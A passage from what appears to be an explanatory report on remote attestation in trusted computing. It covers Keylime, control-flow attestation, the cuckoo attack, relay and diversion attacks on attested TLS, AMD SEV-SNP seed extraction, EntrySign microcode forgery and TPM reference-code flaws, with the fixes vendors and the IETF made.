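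Researchers have extended IMA to cover containers, text files and other things it missed. *PDRIMA* (2025) notes that all these extensions still depend on a correct kernel. An attacker who takes over the kernel can't remove earlier entries from PCR 10, but can stop IMA from adding new ones.

### Checking again and again

Keylime is an open-source attestation system whose verifier repeatedly fetches a quote and the IMA log from each machine. In a test described in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), researchers ran a script that was not on the approved list. Keylime could detect such a violation in under a second and then revoke the server's network and disk encryption keys, which cuts it off from other machines. Measuring files with IMA did not noticeably slow the server, even during a Linux kernel compile, which opens and runs many files.

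Frequent checks give an attacker less time after running an unapproved file, but they still cover the same start-up logs, IMA logs and PCR values, according to Keylime's *Attestation Security*. Keylime doesn't inspect the memory of running programs, as *TPM-Attest* (2026) notes in a comparison with anti-cheat software, so the attacker inside the records program would pass every check.

Keylime is also hard to operate. Its simplest policy is a list of "golden" file hashes. When an operating system updates itself, it installs files whose hashes are not on the list, and the verifier cannot distinguish this from an intrusion. A 2025 case study by Ruffin and colleagues, as summarised by Sasaki and colleagues, found that unexpected updates did cause such false alarms and identified five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection. Generating the policy automatically as updates arrive reduced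 these problems. Operators can also prevent false alarms by configuring Keylime to ignore whole directories, but Wang described how attackers can exploit this. An attacker can run a tool once in an ignored directory, where Keylime disregards its log entry, then move it elsewhere and run it again without being recorded.

### Attesting the path a program takes

In *control-flow attestation*, the machine hashes the sequence of steps a program takes as it runs, and the verifier compares the result with the sequences that the program's code permits.

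Suppose the records program reads a request (step 1), checks the sender's permission (step 2) and sends the record (step 3). With the toy hash from earlier sections, (10·old + 7·new + 3) mod 97, and a starting value of 0, the normal path gives 10, then 20, then 30. An attacker who uses the bug to jump from step 1 to step 3 produces 10, then 27. The verifier can see that the program skipped the permission check, although its file is unchanged.

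The verifier has to know every permitted path. This is manageable for a small industrial controller, but a database server has so many branches and loops that nobody could list all its paths. An attacker may also be able to do harm without leaving a permitted path. If they change the patient number in memory after step 2, the program sends the wrong record but the hash is still 30.

Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* that two early systems of this kind, C-FLAT and LO-FAT, also assume that memory holds what the program wrote there. *Rowhammer* attacks violate this assumption. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and an attacker who accesses one row of cells rapidly enough can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip their bits. An ordinary program can gain control of the kernel by flipping the right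 bits.

Herrmann and colleagues built a prototype, HammerWatch, meant to report such attacks to a verifier. Error-correcting memory reports bits that have flipped, and some newer memory chips count how often each row is accessed and raise an alert when the count is too high. HammerWatch collects both kinds of warning and extends a PCR with each one. The attacker has to hammer the memory before gaining control of the kernel, so the warnings should already be in the PCR by the time the attacker could suppress them. This works only if each warning passes from the hardware through Linux's system log to the TPM before the attacker can finish the attack.

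The verifier accepts a machine that has fewer than three warnings of each kind. In 20,000 simulated runs, half of them attacks, it made no mistakes. The team had to simulate the warnings because memory controllers do not show the row-count alerts to software, and it generated the access patterns itself because few suitable recordings exist. The perfect score therefore shows mainly that the protocol works when attacks and normal use are easy to tell apart. This is much harder on real machines, because memory makers do not disclose the counts at which their chips raise an alert, and researchers disagree about which signs distinguish an attack from a heavy workload or a failing chip. A restart also clears the PCR, so an attacker who can survive one can erase the record. The team assumes that other software would detect such an attacker.

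### Why a list of hashes is a brittle policy

When someone discovers the bug in the records program, the hospital has to remove the program's hash from its approved list, even though the program itself has not changed. The hospital also has to add the corrected version's hash before any server installs that version, or the verifier will reject the updated servers.

Haldar and colleagues were concerned about programs with many separate patches, which administrators may install in any combination. If each of *n* patches is either installed or not, the program has 2ⁿ possible versions. Ten patches give 1,024 versions and twenty give more than a million, even if the order of installation makes no difference. The verifier's list of accepted measurements becomes outdated, and owners may delay security patches so that their software still matches it. A vendor that ships each release as one complete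 image avoids this multiplication, but a server still combines software from many vendors.

Vendors often do not supply the hashes. In *What does Remote Attestation buy you?*, Garrett notes that some computer makers have published the final value of PCR 0 in the text files that accompany their firmware. Garrett wanted makers to publish the expected value of each measurement that contributes to that value, along with hashes for device drivers and operating system components.

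### Attesting properties instead of programs

Haldar and colleagues proposed *semantic attestation*, in which the machine reports what a program can do. The program runs inside a language virtual machine, such as Java's, which is a single program that carries out another program's instructions, unlike a cloud virtual machine. The relying party verifies the language virtual machine by its hash, as usual, and then has it check or enforce particular rules.

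The hospital could have the virtual machine check that the records program uses only a restricted set of network functions, or monitor the program's inputs as it runs. It could also send its own analysis code for the virtual machine to run on the program. An updated records program would pass without a new entry on any list, as long as it met the same requirements. The team built a prototype with two applications, a peer-to-peer network and a system that distributes calculations among many computers.

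The hospital now has to trust the people who wrote the virtual machine and the analysis code. A mistake in either could produce a false assurance about every program the virtual machine runs. The hospital also has to express its requirements as rules a machine can check. A language like Java prevents an overlong name from overwriting memory, so the bug in the example could not occur in this form. But if the developers misunderstood which doctors may see which records, the program could obey all the network rules and still show records to the wrong people. No analysis can answer every question about what an arbitrary program will do, so some rules the hospital cares about will be impossible to check.

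Sadeghi and Stüble's *property-based attestation*, also from 2004, leaves the judgement to a certifier, who can be a person or an organisation. The certifier examines a version of the software and signs a statement that software with that hash has a certain property, such as keeping patients' files separate. The hospital's policy names the property and the certifiers it accepts. This makes updates easier to handle, because the certifier signs a new statement for each new version and the hospital's policy stays the same. It also protects the owner's privacy.

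The hospital now depends on the certifier's competence and honesty. A certifier who overlooked the bug would have certified the flawed program. After the bug is discovered, the flawed servers continue to pass until the certifier withdraws the statement and the hospital learns of it. Sadeghi and Stüble's approach can cover properties that no automatic analysis can establish, since an expert can read the code and the documentation. But someone has to pay for that work with every release, and a certifier under pressure to keep up may examine each version less carefully.

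### From source code to hash

An auditor reads source code, but the server loads the binary that a compiler produces from it. To check that the binary came from that source, the auditor compiles the source independently and compares the hash of the result with the attested measurement. This works only if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that the same source, tools and settings always produce the same bytes. Even then, the auditor has to assume that the compiler does not insert hidden code, a problem that a later section discusses.

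Ordinary builds of the same source code often differ in trivial ways. A compiler may write the date or the name of the directory it ran in into the binary. Two computers may list the same files in a different order. Any of these differences changes the hash, so an auditor can't tell whether a mismatch comes from one of them or from a backdoor.

*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) measured how often outsiders can make this comparison for enclaves and confidential virtual machines. The team took candidates from a public list of open-source SGX projects and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces, and kept 115 that were still active. Of these, 88 lacked source code, a reference measurement (either published or calculable from a released binary), or both. The team tried to build the other 27 from their public instructions and asked the developers for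 help when a build failed or its measurement did not match.

They reproduced the measurements of seven projects from public information and three more with the developers' help. That is ten of 115, or 8.7 per cent, and 37 per cent of the 27 that they could test. One of the seven was the service that the messaging app Signal uses to find which of a user's contacts have accounts. All ten were among the 84 non-academic projects, and success varied with the tools the developers used:

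| Main build system | Non-academic projects | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that fix the exact version of every input (Bazel, Nix, Yocto) | 7 | 3 |
| Ready-made Docker images | 9 | 2 |
| Docker build files | 11 | 2 |
| Not specified | 57 | 3 |

The differences between build systems were statistically significant, although adding or removing one project would noticeably change the rate in any of the first three rows. Rates also differed between SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, but not significantly.

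Of the 88 untestable projects, 59 had published source code but no reference measurement. A missing reference matters a great deal to someone who sends data to a service that another company runs, but little to a hospital that builds and runs the program itself, because the hospital can take the measurement from its own build.

When developers explained a mismatch, the cause was often mundane. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework needed a particular directory name, which the developers supplied. Each build of an SGX version of the MongoDB database generated a new certificate and included it in the measured contents, so no two builds could match. Secret Network, a blockchain that promises to keep its users' contracts private, included a signature made with an undisclosed key in its SGX enclave. Its users could read the source code but could not confirm that the enclave was running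 it. A newer version for AMD processors was reproducible.

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 maintainers of SGX projects. Only one said that reproducibility was a priority. Another had assigned an employee to the problem, and that employee needed five or six weeks to make the build more reproducible. The maintainer who prioritized reproducibility said that customers often lost interest when they learned what verification involved and were content to tick a box. One maintainer objected that users can check an urgent fix only if the developers publish its source code, which can show attackers the bug before everyone has installed the fix.

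Outsiders who can't rebuild a program could rely on a build that runs inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the source code to the binary. They would then have to trust the enclave's maker and the build software. *Transparency logs* help with a different danger, which is that a developer might give one customer a special version. Such a log is public, and its operator cannot alter or remove entries without detection. If the hospital's verifier accepts only programs that appear in the log, a developer who wants to get a malicious version accepted has to leave a permanent public record of it.

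A log can also record a verifier's decisions. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes storing Keylime's policies in a public log called Rekor, along with the links between endorsement keys and attestation keys. If auditors later learn that an attacker had compromised the service that registers keys, they can work out which attestation results to discard. Once its bug was known, the hospital could use similar records to find out which servers had run the flawed program and when, but not whether anyone had sent them the overlong name.

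## How does the checker know which machine is answering?

An infected computer can forward the verifier's challenge to a clean computer and return the clean computer's quote as its own. The verifier can then confirm that the quote is fresh, that a genuine TPM signed it and that every measurement is on the approved list, without detecting that the quote describes a different computer.

### The cuckoo attack

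Suppose Alice checks her laptop for malware by connecting a small device that she trusts. The device sends the laptop a nonce and asks for a quote. Malware on the laptop forwards the nonce over the internet to the attacker's computer, M. M has loaded only approved software, so its TPM signs a quote with good measurements. The malware passes this quote to Alice's device, and every check succeeds. Alice then types her passwords into the laptop, and the malware records them. Parno named this the *cuckoo attack* in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008), after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

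The TPM maker's certificate does not prevent the attack, because it proves only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM. Encrypting the passwords to the TPM would not help either. Alice would be using the key of the attacker's TPM, and the TPM specification does not guarantee protection against someone who has physical possession of the chip. Direct anonymous attestation also does not prevent the attack, because it is designed to hide which TPM signed.

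Parno wrote the problem out in logic to find the faulty step. In slightly simplified notation, On(*t*, *c*) means TPM *t* is inside computer *c*, and Secure(*c*) means nobody has tampered with *c*'s hardware.

| | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TrustedPerson(*p*) ∧ Vouches(*p*, *c*) → Secure(*c*) | A computer is physically secure if a trusted person vouches for it |
| 2 | On(*t*, *c*) ∧ ¬Secure(*c*) → ¬TrustedTPM(*t*) | A TPM in an insecure computer is untrusted |
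| 3 | On(*t*, *c*) ∧ Secure(*c*) → TrustedTPM(*t*) | A TPM in a secure computer is trusted |
| 4 | On(*t*, *c*) ∧ TrustedTPM(*t*) → TrustedComputer(*c*) | A trusted TPM makes its computer trusted, by attesting its software |
| 5 | On(*t*, *c*) ∧ ¬TrustedTPM(*t*) → ¬TrustedComputer(*c*) | An untrusted TPM makes its computer untrusted |
| 6 | Reports(*c*, *t*) → On(*t*, *c*) | If a computer reports that it contains a TPM, it does |

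Alice trusts herself and vouches for her laptop, C. The attacker's TPM, T, is in M, which is not secure because the attacker can open it. Malware makes C report that it contains T. Two derivations follow, with the axiom used at each step in brackets:

Secure(C) [1]; On(T, C) [6]; TrustedTPM(T) [3]; TrustedComputer(C) [4]

On(T, M) and ¬Secure(M), so ¬TrustedTPM(T) [2]; with On(T, C), ¬TrustedComputer(C) [5]

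The axioms imply that the laptop is both trusted and untrusted. Alice does not notice the contradiction because she does not know that M exists and so completes only the first derivation. Parno attributed the contradiction to axiom 6, which assumes that a claim made by the computer under examination is true.

### Cutting the network and timing the answer

The attack can still work if the laptop is cut off from M, whether Alice disconnects it or her device plugs the network socket and jams the wireless signal. None of the six axioms mentions a network, so removing the network doesn't resolve the contradiction. Someone who holds M can extract its TPM's private key, as a later section describes, and give the malware that key, its certificate and a list of good PCR values. The malware can then imitate M's TPM on Alice's laptop while offline.

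Alice's device could instead time the answer, since a reply from a distant computer takes longer than one from inside the laptop. This failed in 2008 because TPMs took half a second or more to sign, and the time varied a lot between brands and even between signatures on the same chip. The extra delay from contacting a distant computer was too small to notice. Discrete TPMs are still slow, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites a 2025 measurement of about 550 milliseconds for one quote. Even with a fast chip, timing would not catch malware that already has the extracted key.

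Removing the malware first would also resolve the contradiction, but Alice was using the TPM to find out whether there was any. Pioneer, a timing test covered in a later section, is meant to avoid this circular problem without special hardware.

### A wire, a label or a trusted person

Parno concluded that axiom 6 had to be replaced with a rule that does not depend on the computer's own report. He offered two:

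Wired(*t*, *c*) → On(*t*, *c*)

TrustedPerson(*p*) ∧ Identifies(*p*, *t*, *c*) → On(*t*, *c*)

Under the first rule, Alice's device connects to the TPM over a channel that software cannot redirect. Parno thought a new socket wired straight to the TPM would be the most secure option, because it leaves the user little to get wrong and needs no secret. But it would need the whole industry's cooperation, which he considered unlikely. Existing sockets are unsuitable because a USB device cannot communicate until the computer addresses it, and a FireWire device would have to reach the TPM through memory addresses that malware can reassign. Parno also considered a button that starts a trusted program to connect the device to the TPM, but malware could answer first if the user plugged in the device before pressing the button.

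Under the second rule, someone Alice trusts tells her which TPM is in the laptop. The manufacturer could print a fingerprint of the TPM's key on the case, as a barcode or a string of letters and digits. Of the options he thought manufacturers might adopt, Parno preferred the string because a device that accepts typed characters can be simpler than one with a camera. On a public computer, though, an attacker could stick a new label over the old one.

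A third party could also sign a certificate linking a TPM to a particular machine, but it would first have to establish that link by one of the other methods. The certificate must describe the machine well enough for Alice to recognise it. The router serial numbers described earlier work this way, with the manufacturer as the trusted third party, as does the Trusted Computing Group's platform certificate.

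All these repairs rely on trust in something outside the protocol, whether the wiring, the label or the signer. Alice can at least read the label on her laptop, but a cloud customer has never seen the server.

### Diverting an attested connection

Cloud customers usually reach a confidential virtual machine through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The client and the server each choose a secret number and send a public *key share* calculated from it. In a toy example, each share is 5 raised to the secret number, modulo 23. A client with the secret 6 sends 8, and a server with the secret 13 sends 21. Each raises the other's share to its own secret, modulo 23, and both get 18, from which they derive the encryption keys. With realistically large numbers, an eavesdropper who sees both shares cannot feasibly work out the shared result. The server also signs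 the exchange with the private key belonging to its certificate, which shows whose server it is.

*Attested TLS* adds evidence about the server's software. Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF proposal called TLS-a send this evidence in place of the certificate. The server signs the exchange with a temporary key, and the evidence covers that key. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that the client then never learns whose server it has reached. In a *diversion attack*, someone who controls the network sends the connection to another server that runs the same software in an enclave or confidential virtual machine. That server may be in another data centre or, as Sardar (2025) notes, in the same one. An attacker who has compromised one such machine anywhere can use it against connections meant for any of the others.

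Keeping the certificate as well as the evidence restores the server's identity. However, in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) describe a relay attack that still works when diversion does not. They studied designs that send the evidence during the *handshake*, the opening exchange of a TLS connection. Such evidence has to contain something that ties it to the connection. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches protocol designs for attacks, to test seven choices: the random number that every TLS client sends, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public signing key, a value that TLS software derives early in the handshake, and three combinations of these. None of the seven prevented a client from accepting evidence from a different machine.

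Cocos AI, a platform on which several organisations can compute on their data together, used the method described earlier for AMD's reports. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina explain in *TLS and TEEs* that the virtual machine generates a signing key pair, hashes the public key together with the client's nonce and puts the hash in its attestation report.

The report covers the signing key but not the key share, which is 21 in the toy example. An attacker who has obtained the private signing key can choose the secret 7, send its share, 17, instead of 21, sign the altered exchange and pass on the genuine report. The client finds the right nonce, key and measurements in the report and calculates the shared number 12, which the attacker can also calculate. The attacker reads the client's data and forwards it to the real virtual machine over a second connection, so the client still gets correct results.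 A report containing a hashed public key therefore shows where a connection ends only if the private key has never left the virtual machine.

### How serious is the relay attack?

The public catalogue of security flaws lists the Cocos AI problem as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, it affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors. Miladinovic and his co-authors accepted the finding, but pointed out that the attacker first has to get the key out of the protected virtual machine. Cocos AI makes a new key for every connection, so the attacker would also have to act quickly. Someone who can read the virtual machine's memory in that time could probably read the customer's data there too, without relaying anything.

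A key can also leak without anyone reading memory. Sardar, Dubeyko and their co-authors point out that some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while signalling success. An attacker might be able to guess a signing key generated from such numbers, or the secret behind the key share. The researchers do not show that this exposed any attested TLS product.

The team also compares its score of 7.5 with those of several hardware attacks on confidential computing, which range from 2.5 to 5.9, and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links. The comparison is not very informative, because two of the physical attacks in it have no score. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security promises. The team's list of published flaws in early attestation also includes one that is not a relay attack, in which a product's generated policies failed to detect some substituted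 software images.

News reports went further, and SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also confused the two attacks, describing the flaw as a diversion attack but citing the seven tests of the relay attack. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a reply from another vendor, called the research excellent but said the researchers had broken one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. That is a fair account of the relay attack, but the diversion attack does reflect a limit of ordinary attestation, because the evidence identifies the software but not who operates it.

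### How vendors and the IETF responded

Sardar and his co-authors reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026 and planned to tie its evidence to the handshake's keys. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its demonstration software. An IETF draft with the same weakness was withdrawn that month, and Edgeless Systems, which makes Contrast, published its own advisory. Privasys moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake in September. By then, the researchers considered Contrast and Meta's system the remaining vulnerable implementations.

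Meta uses attested TLS for Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp. The security firm Trail of Bits audited this system without finding the relay attack, and Miladinovic and colleagues note that the audit did not use formal methods. At the time, Meta put only the client's ordinary TLS random number in the evidence. Its updated specification uses an attestation nonce and the server's public key, the same combination that failed in Cocos AI.

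The IETF formed a working group on attested connections, called SEAT, which Sardar (2026) says is the first IETF group whose charter includes formal analysis. Two of the proposals it has discussed differ on when to send the evidence. One sends it during the TLS handshake. The other, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues' *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (2026), completes the handshake first and then exchanges evidence over the encrypted connection. The evidence can then depend on a value that only the two ends of that connection can calculate. A relay creates two connections with different values, so evidence from one does not match the other's value.

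Sardar therefore has a stake in the second proposal, but four of his co-authors on it also wrote the early one. Eric Rescorla, who edited the TLS 1.3 standard, objected in *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter* that the early proposal added a message to TLS and extended the way TLS derives its keys, both of which the charter forbids. He gave no opinion on its security. The authors revised the proposal. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues say that the new version still allows relaying during the handshake, because its evidence includes no secret shared by client and server. The new version also adds attestation after the handshake, which might stop the attack but would make the early part unnecessary. At the group's March 2026 meeting, 7 participants had read the latest revision and 19 had not, according to the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*.

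When attestation happens after the handshake, the encrypted connection already works before the evidence arrives, so an application may start sending confidential data too early. Paul Wouters raised this problem in the discussion recorded in the IETF's *SEAT* minutes, and he did not see how a formal analysis of the protocol could rule it out.

### Tying the evidence to the key share

*TLSLatch*, a design by Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, deals with both problems. It keeps the ordinary certificate and puts this value in the evidence:

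*b* = H(server role, type of key exchange, server's key share)

In the toy example, the evidence contains a hash of 21. If the attacker substitutes 17, the client computes a different hash and the check fails. If the attacker passes on the 21, the check succeeds, but the attacker cannot calculate 18 without knowing the 13. A program on the client's computer holds back all protected data until both the evidence and the certificate have passed.

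The key share is public, so the virtual machine must not attest to a share that an attacker supplies. A small observer program inside the virtual machine watches outgoing traffic and requests evidence only for shares that a local connection has sent. Sardar and his co-authors argue that evidence needs to include a shared secret to prevent relaying. Gu and colleagues instead assume in their proof that the observer, the kernel and the TLS software keep the server's secret inside the virtual machine. The verifier can measure those programs, but a bug in the observer could still allow the attack.

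TLSLatch also fails against an attacker who has the service's certificate key and a genuine machine that the client's policy accepts. The attacker does not have to copy anything from the real server, because the evidence correctly describes the attacker's own machine. The attacker may then be able to read the data by tampering with that machine's hardware.

### Vouching for where the machine is

To rule out that attacker, the customer needs to know who physically controls the server. The processor can show only whether two enclaves are running on the same machine. In the protocol by Sasaki and colleagues, enclaves from the same signer derive the same key only if they are, so one can reject evidence relayed from another machine. This does not tell a distant customer where the machine is.

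The simplest approach is a list of approved processors. SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and CCA all provide an identifier for each chip, in the evidence or in the maker's certificates, and the verifier rejects any chip whose identifier is not on its list. Sakurai explains that this still works after an attacker has extracted an attestation key from their own server, because the maker's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier. The attacker can forge only reports that identify that server, which is not on the list. But someone has to compile the list and keep it current, and participants in the IETF discussions have asked how a relying party would get the legitimate identifiers.

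AMD issues its provider key only to registered cloud providers, so the key can replace a list of machines. It also keeps customers from recognising individual servers. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a statement containing a machine's identifier, but they work only with Intel's designs.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea to all four designs. An organisation checks the maker's evidence for each of its machines, reads the chip's identifier and signs a certificate containing it. The verifier first performs ordinary attestation, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the certificate. If the organisation sells a machine or suspects a break-in, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for the chip maker. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel TDX. Sakurai used an emulator for Arm's CCA because no production hardware was available.

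Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, link the confidential virtual machine's evidence to a quote from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. They want to stop an attacker from running the virtual machine at home while forwarding the TPM requests to a real server in the cloud. When the customer rents a whole physical server, the protection works in this order:

1. A dynamic start measures the host's software, including a virtual TPM, into the server's physical TPM.
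2. The physical TPM seals the virtual TPM's attestation key to those measurements, so only the approved host software can use it.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of that key in its own report.
4. The verifier checks Intel's certificates, the provider's certificates and the link between the two reports.

For ordinary rented virtual machines, the provider runs the virtual TPM, and the verifier compares its PCRs with the measurements in Intel's quote. Two machines that start the same software can record the same values, so a match doesn't prove that both reports came from one server. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that this version depends on the provider's operational integrity and gives a weaker guarantee.

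The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a shared registry of chip identifiers and their locations. According to Sakurai, registration can require members to inspect a machine in person or fit it with a tamper-evident radio tag, and a majority must approve each addition.

| Repair | Whom or what the client must also trust |
|---|---|
| TLSLatch | No outside organisation, but the observer program in the virtual machine |
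| List of approved processors | Whoever compiles the list |
| AMD's provider key | The cloud provider, and AMD's decision about who counts as one |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner who signs |
| TEE Anchor | The organisation that signs: its root key, its physical security and its suppliers |
| Proof of Cloud | The cloud provider's physical security and certificates, and the TPM's maker |
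| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A majority of the members, and whoever inspected the machine |

Most of these fixes require customers to trust the cloud provider again, but only to guard the building and identify its machines correctly. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. That argument is reasonable for a customer worried about thieves, but less so if the concern is that a government might compel the provider to cooperate.

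Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also mitigates the relay attack on TLS, because stealing the signing key would require physical access to a guarded machine. This is true only if the key cannot leak in other ways, but bugs in the customer's program or poor random numbers could expose it even in a well-guarded building. A client that relies on TEE Anchor therefore still benefits from tying evidence to the connection. The client also needs the service's ordinary certificate, because two customers of the same provider may run identical software on endorsed servers, and neither the measurements nor the provider's endorsement shows which customer's copy answered.

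## What happens when the anchor's own code, keys or cryptography fail?

Every repair in the previous section assumes that a genuine chip keeps its private keys secret and signs only true statements. Both assumptions have failed on machines that nobody had opened. Some chip makers made mistakes in their code, some generated weak keys, and some companies shipped products with keys that had leaked. A maker can replace faulty firmware and issue new certificates, but it cannot change the code and secrets built into chips it has already sold.

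### The seed behind AMD's attestation reports

The hash chain behind AMD's SEV-SNP signing keys starts from a root seed, the value for version 255, and anyone who has the seed can calculate every other value in the chain. Shen and Qin used only software to extract the seed from an EPYC 7413, one of AMD's Milan server processors.

The attack began with a flaw in the security processor's boot ROM, which AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details. AMD encrypted some of Milan's firmware, and the boot ROM checked the signature on the encrypted file but not on the decrypted instructions. An attacker who changed the decryption key could therefore turn validly signed firmware into different instructions. The boot ROM checked the decryption key using a secret that is identical in every Milan processor, so a leak from one chip exposed them all. AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check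 a hash of the decrypted firmware, which fixes the flaw.

This flaw let Shen and Qin run their own code on the security processor, but it did not by itself break attestation. The boot ROM treated their code as the oldest firmware version and gave it only the secrets for that version, which do not reveal the secrets for newer versions. AMD had relied on this separation in 2021, when it stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the security version number.

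AMD had also not stopped firmware from writing to the fuses that hold the seed. The boot ROM locks the seed against reading before it starts any other firmware, and Shen and Qin got only zeros when they tried to read it. But a separate circuit programs the fuses, and later firmware can use that circuit so that it can store a computer maker's key for Platform Secure Boot.

An attacker who can write to the fuses that hold a secret seed can learn the seed without reading it. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so the attacker sets one bit to 1 and checks whether the signing key derived from the seed changes. If it does, the bit was 0; otherwise it was already 1. AMD had designed error-detecting codes that would have limited such changes, but had not turned them on. An attacker with write access can also replace AMD's root public key, because Milan's fuses have space for the hash of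 another key, which the boot ROM uses instead. The attacker can then sign firmware labelled as version 255, and the boot ROM will give the firmware the secret for that version, from which the attacker can get the seed.

With the seed, an attacker can sign reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not yet released, so customers cannot block forgeries by requiring a newer version. The forged report can also contain any launch digest, so a host could run a customer's virtual machine in readable memory while reporting that the processor protects it. Each seed belongs to one chip, so a customer with a list of approved processors can still reject forgeries from other chips. A customer who accepts every genuine AMD processor is exposed to anyone who controls a single Milan server.

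Shen and Qin reported the fuse flaw on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that its expert saw no need for action, because an attacker would first have to exploit the boot ROM flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published in May, calls the boot ROM exploit a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents. The notice does not mention the fuses. AMD's answer is inadequate because SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from a host that can install any firmware, and Milan's boot ROM still accepts the old versions.

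AMD cannot rewrite the boot ROM in Milan processors, and a higher version number no longer keeps out someone who has the seed. Customers can refuse reports from Milan or accept them only from chips whose owner they trust. For future processors, Shen and Qin recommend write protection for secret fuses, compulsory error checks and no replacement root key. AMD could also derive its keys from the firmware's contents, as DICE does, but then a server could no longer sign with an older version's key.

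The boot ROM flaw also affects some of AMD's Threadripper PRO workstation processors, which lack versioned keys. Their owners cannot use attestation to check whether someone implanted code before delivery. Shen and Qin suggest rewriting the flash chip with an official firmware image.

### Forged microcode

*Microcode* is the low-level code that a processor uses to carry out program instructions. AMD can correct it with signed patches, which the processor loads each time it starts. Researchers at Google found that AMD processors would also accept patches that AMD had not signed, a flaw they named EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161). *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes their explanation.

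A signature check normally begins by hashing the file. AMD's processors instead used CMAC, a message authentication code that is safe only against people who do not know its key. Someone who has the key can add data to an altered file to bring the result back to the expected value, much as an attacker could extend the toy PCR with 96 to hide an altered bootloader. Every processor contained the key because it needed it to check patches. Nobody had to extract it from a new chip, though, because it was an example key printed in a US government standard for CMAC, and AMD had used it in processors from Zen 1 to at least Zen 4.

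The Google team could therefore make a new public key that the processor mistook for AMD's, and a forged patch that matched the signature on a genuine one. A host's administrator could use forged microcode to read or alter a customer's confidential virtual machine. AMD rated the vulnerability's severity 7.2 out of 10.

Google told AMD about the flaw in September 2024, and AMD sent a fix to its customers in December. In January 2025, ASUS briefly mentioned the fix on a public download page, before Google and AMD announced the flaw on 3 February. Google held back the details and its tools for another month. AMD added Zen 5 processors to the affected list in April.

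AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. The flawed checking routine is in the processor's ROM, so the security processor has to install the corrected routine before the main cores can load a patch. AMD also raised the version numbers so that customers can check an attestation report to see whether a server has the fix. On Milan, the report should show a version number of at least 24 for the SEV firmware. But a host that has extracted its Milan processor's root seed can forge a report with the number 24 and leave the flaw in place.

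Unpatched machines still accept forged microcode. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes a research team that uses these machines to study how AMD's processors work.

Intel had to recover from a similar loss in 2018. Processors save time by executing some instructions before checking whether the program is allowed to run them. If it is not, the processor discards the result, but traces of it remain in the cache. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) used these traces to read the memory of SGX enclaves, including the attestation key inside Intel's quoting enclave. With that key, an attacker could sign quotes for enclaves that did not exist. Because Intel's signatures at the time hid the signer's identity, a verifier could not tell which machine's key had been stolen. Intel changed the microcode, raised the security version number and gave updated machines new attestation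 keys, so verifiers could refuse the old ones. Intel could recover this way because the attack had not exposed the secrets in the processor's fuses.

### A mistake shared by many TPMs

Many companies build their TPMs from reference code published by the Trusted Computing Group, so a mistake in that code can affect products from several of them. Intel researchers found two such mistakes, which became public on 11 August 2026. CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) lists AMD and Intel as affected, four other vendors as unaffected and 31 as unknown. An attacker needs privileged access to the TPM to exploit either flaw, and malware that controls the operating system already has that access.

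The flaw CVE-2026-6726 undermines credential activation, the enrolment procedure in which a TPM should release a server's secret only if it holds the attestation key named in the challenge. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026), the code kept keys and unfinished hash calculations in the same memory slots and did not erase old data between uses. A TPM could therefore pass this check for a key it did not hold. An attacker could obtain a certificate for an attestation key made in software and then sign false quotes with that key.

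The other flaw, CVE-2026-6727, leaks information through the time a TPM takes to decrypt a message with an RSA key. An attacker who times many decryptions could recover the secret from an enrolment challenge without passing the TPM's check, and so enrol a false key.

Some accounts wrongly describe the problem as an "out of bounds" read, which the Trusted Computing Group's advisory does not support. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* uses this description in its opening summary, in almost the same words as AMD's notice about an earlier TPM flaw. TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (2026) repeated it.

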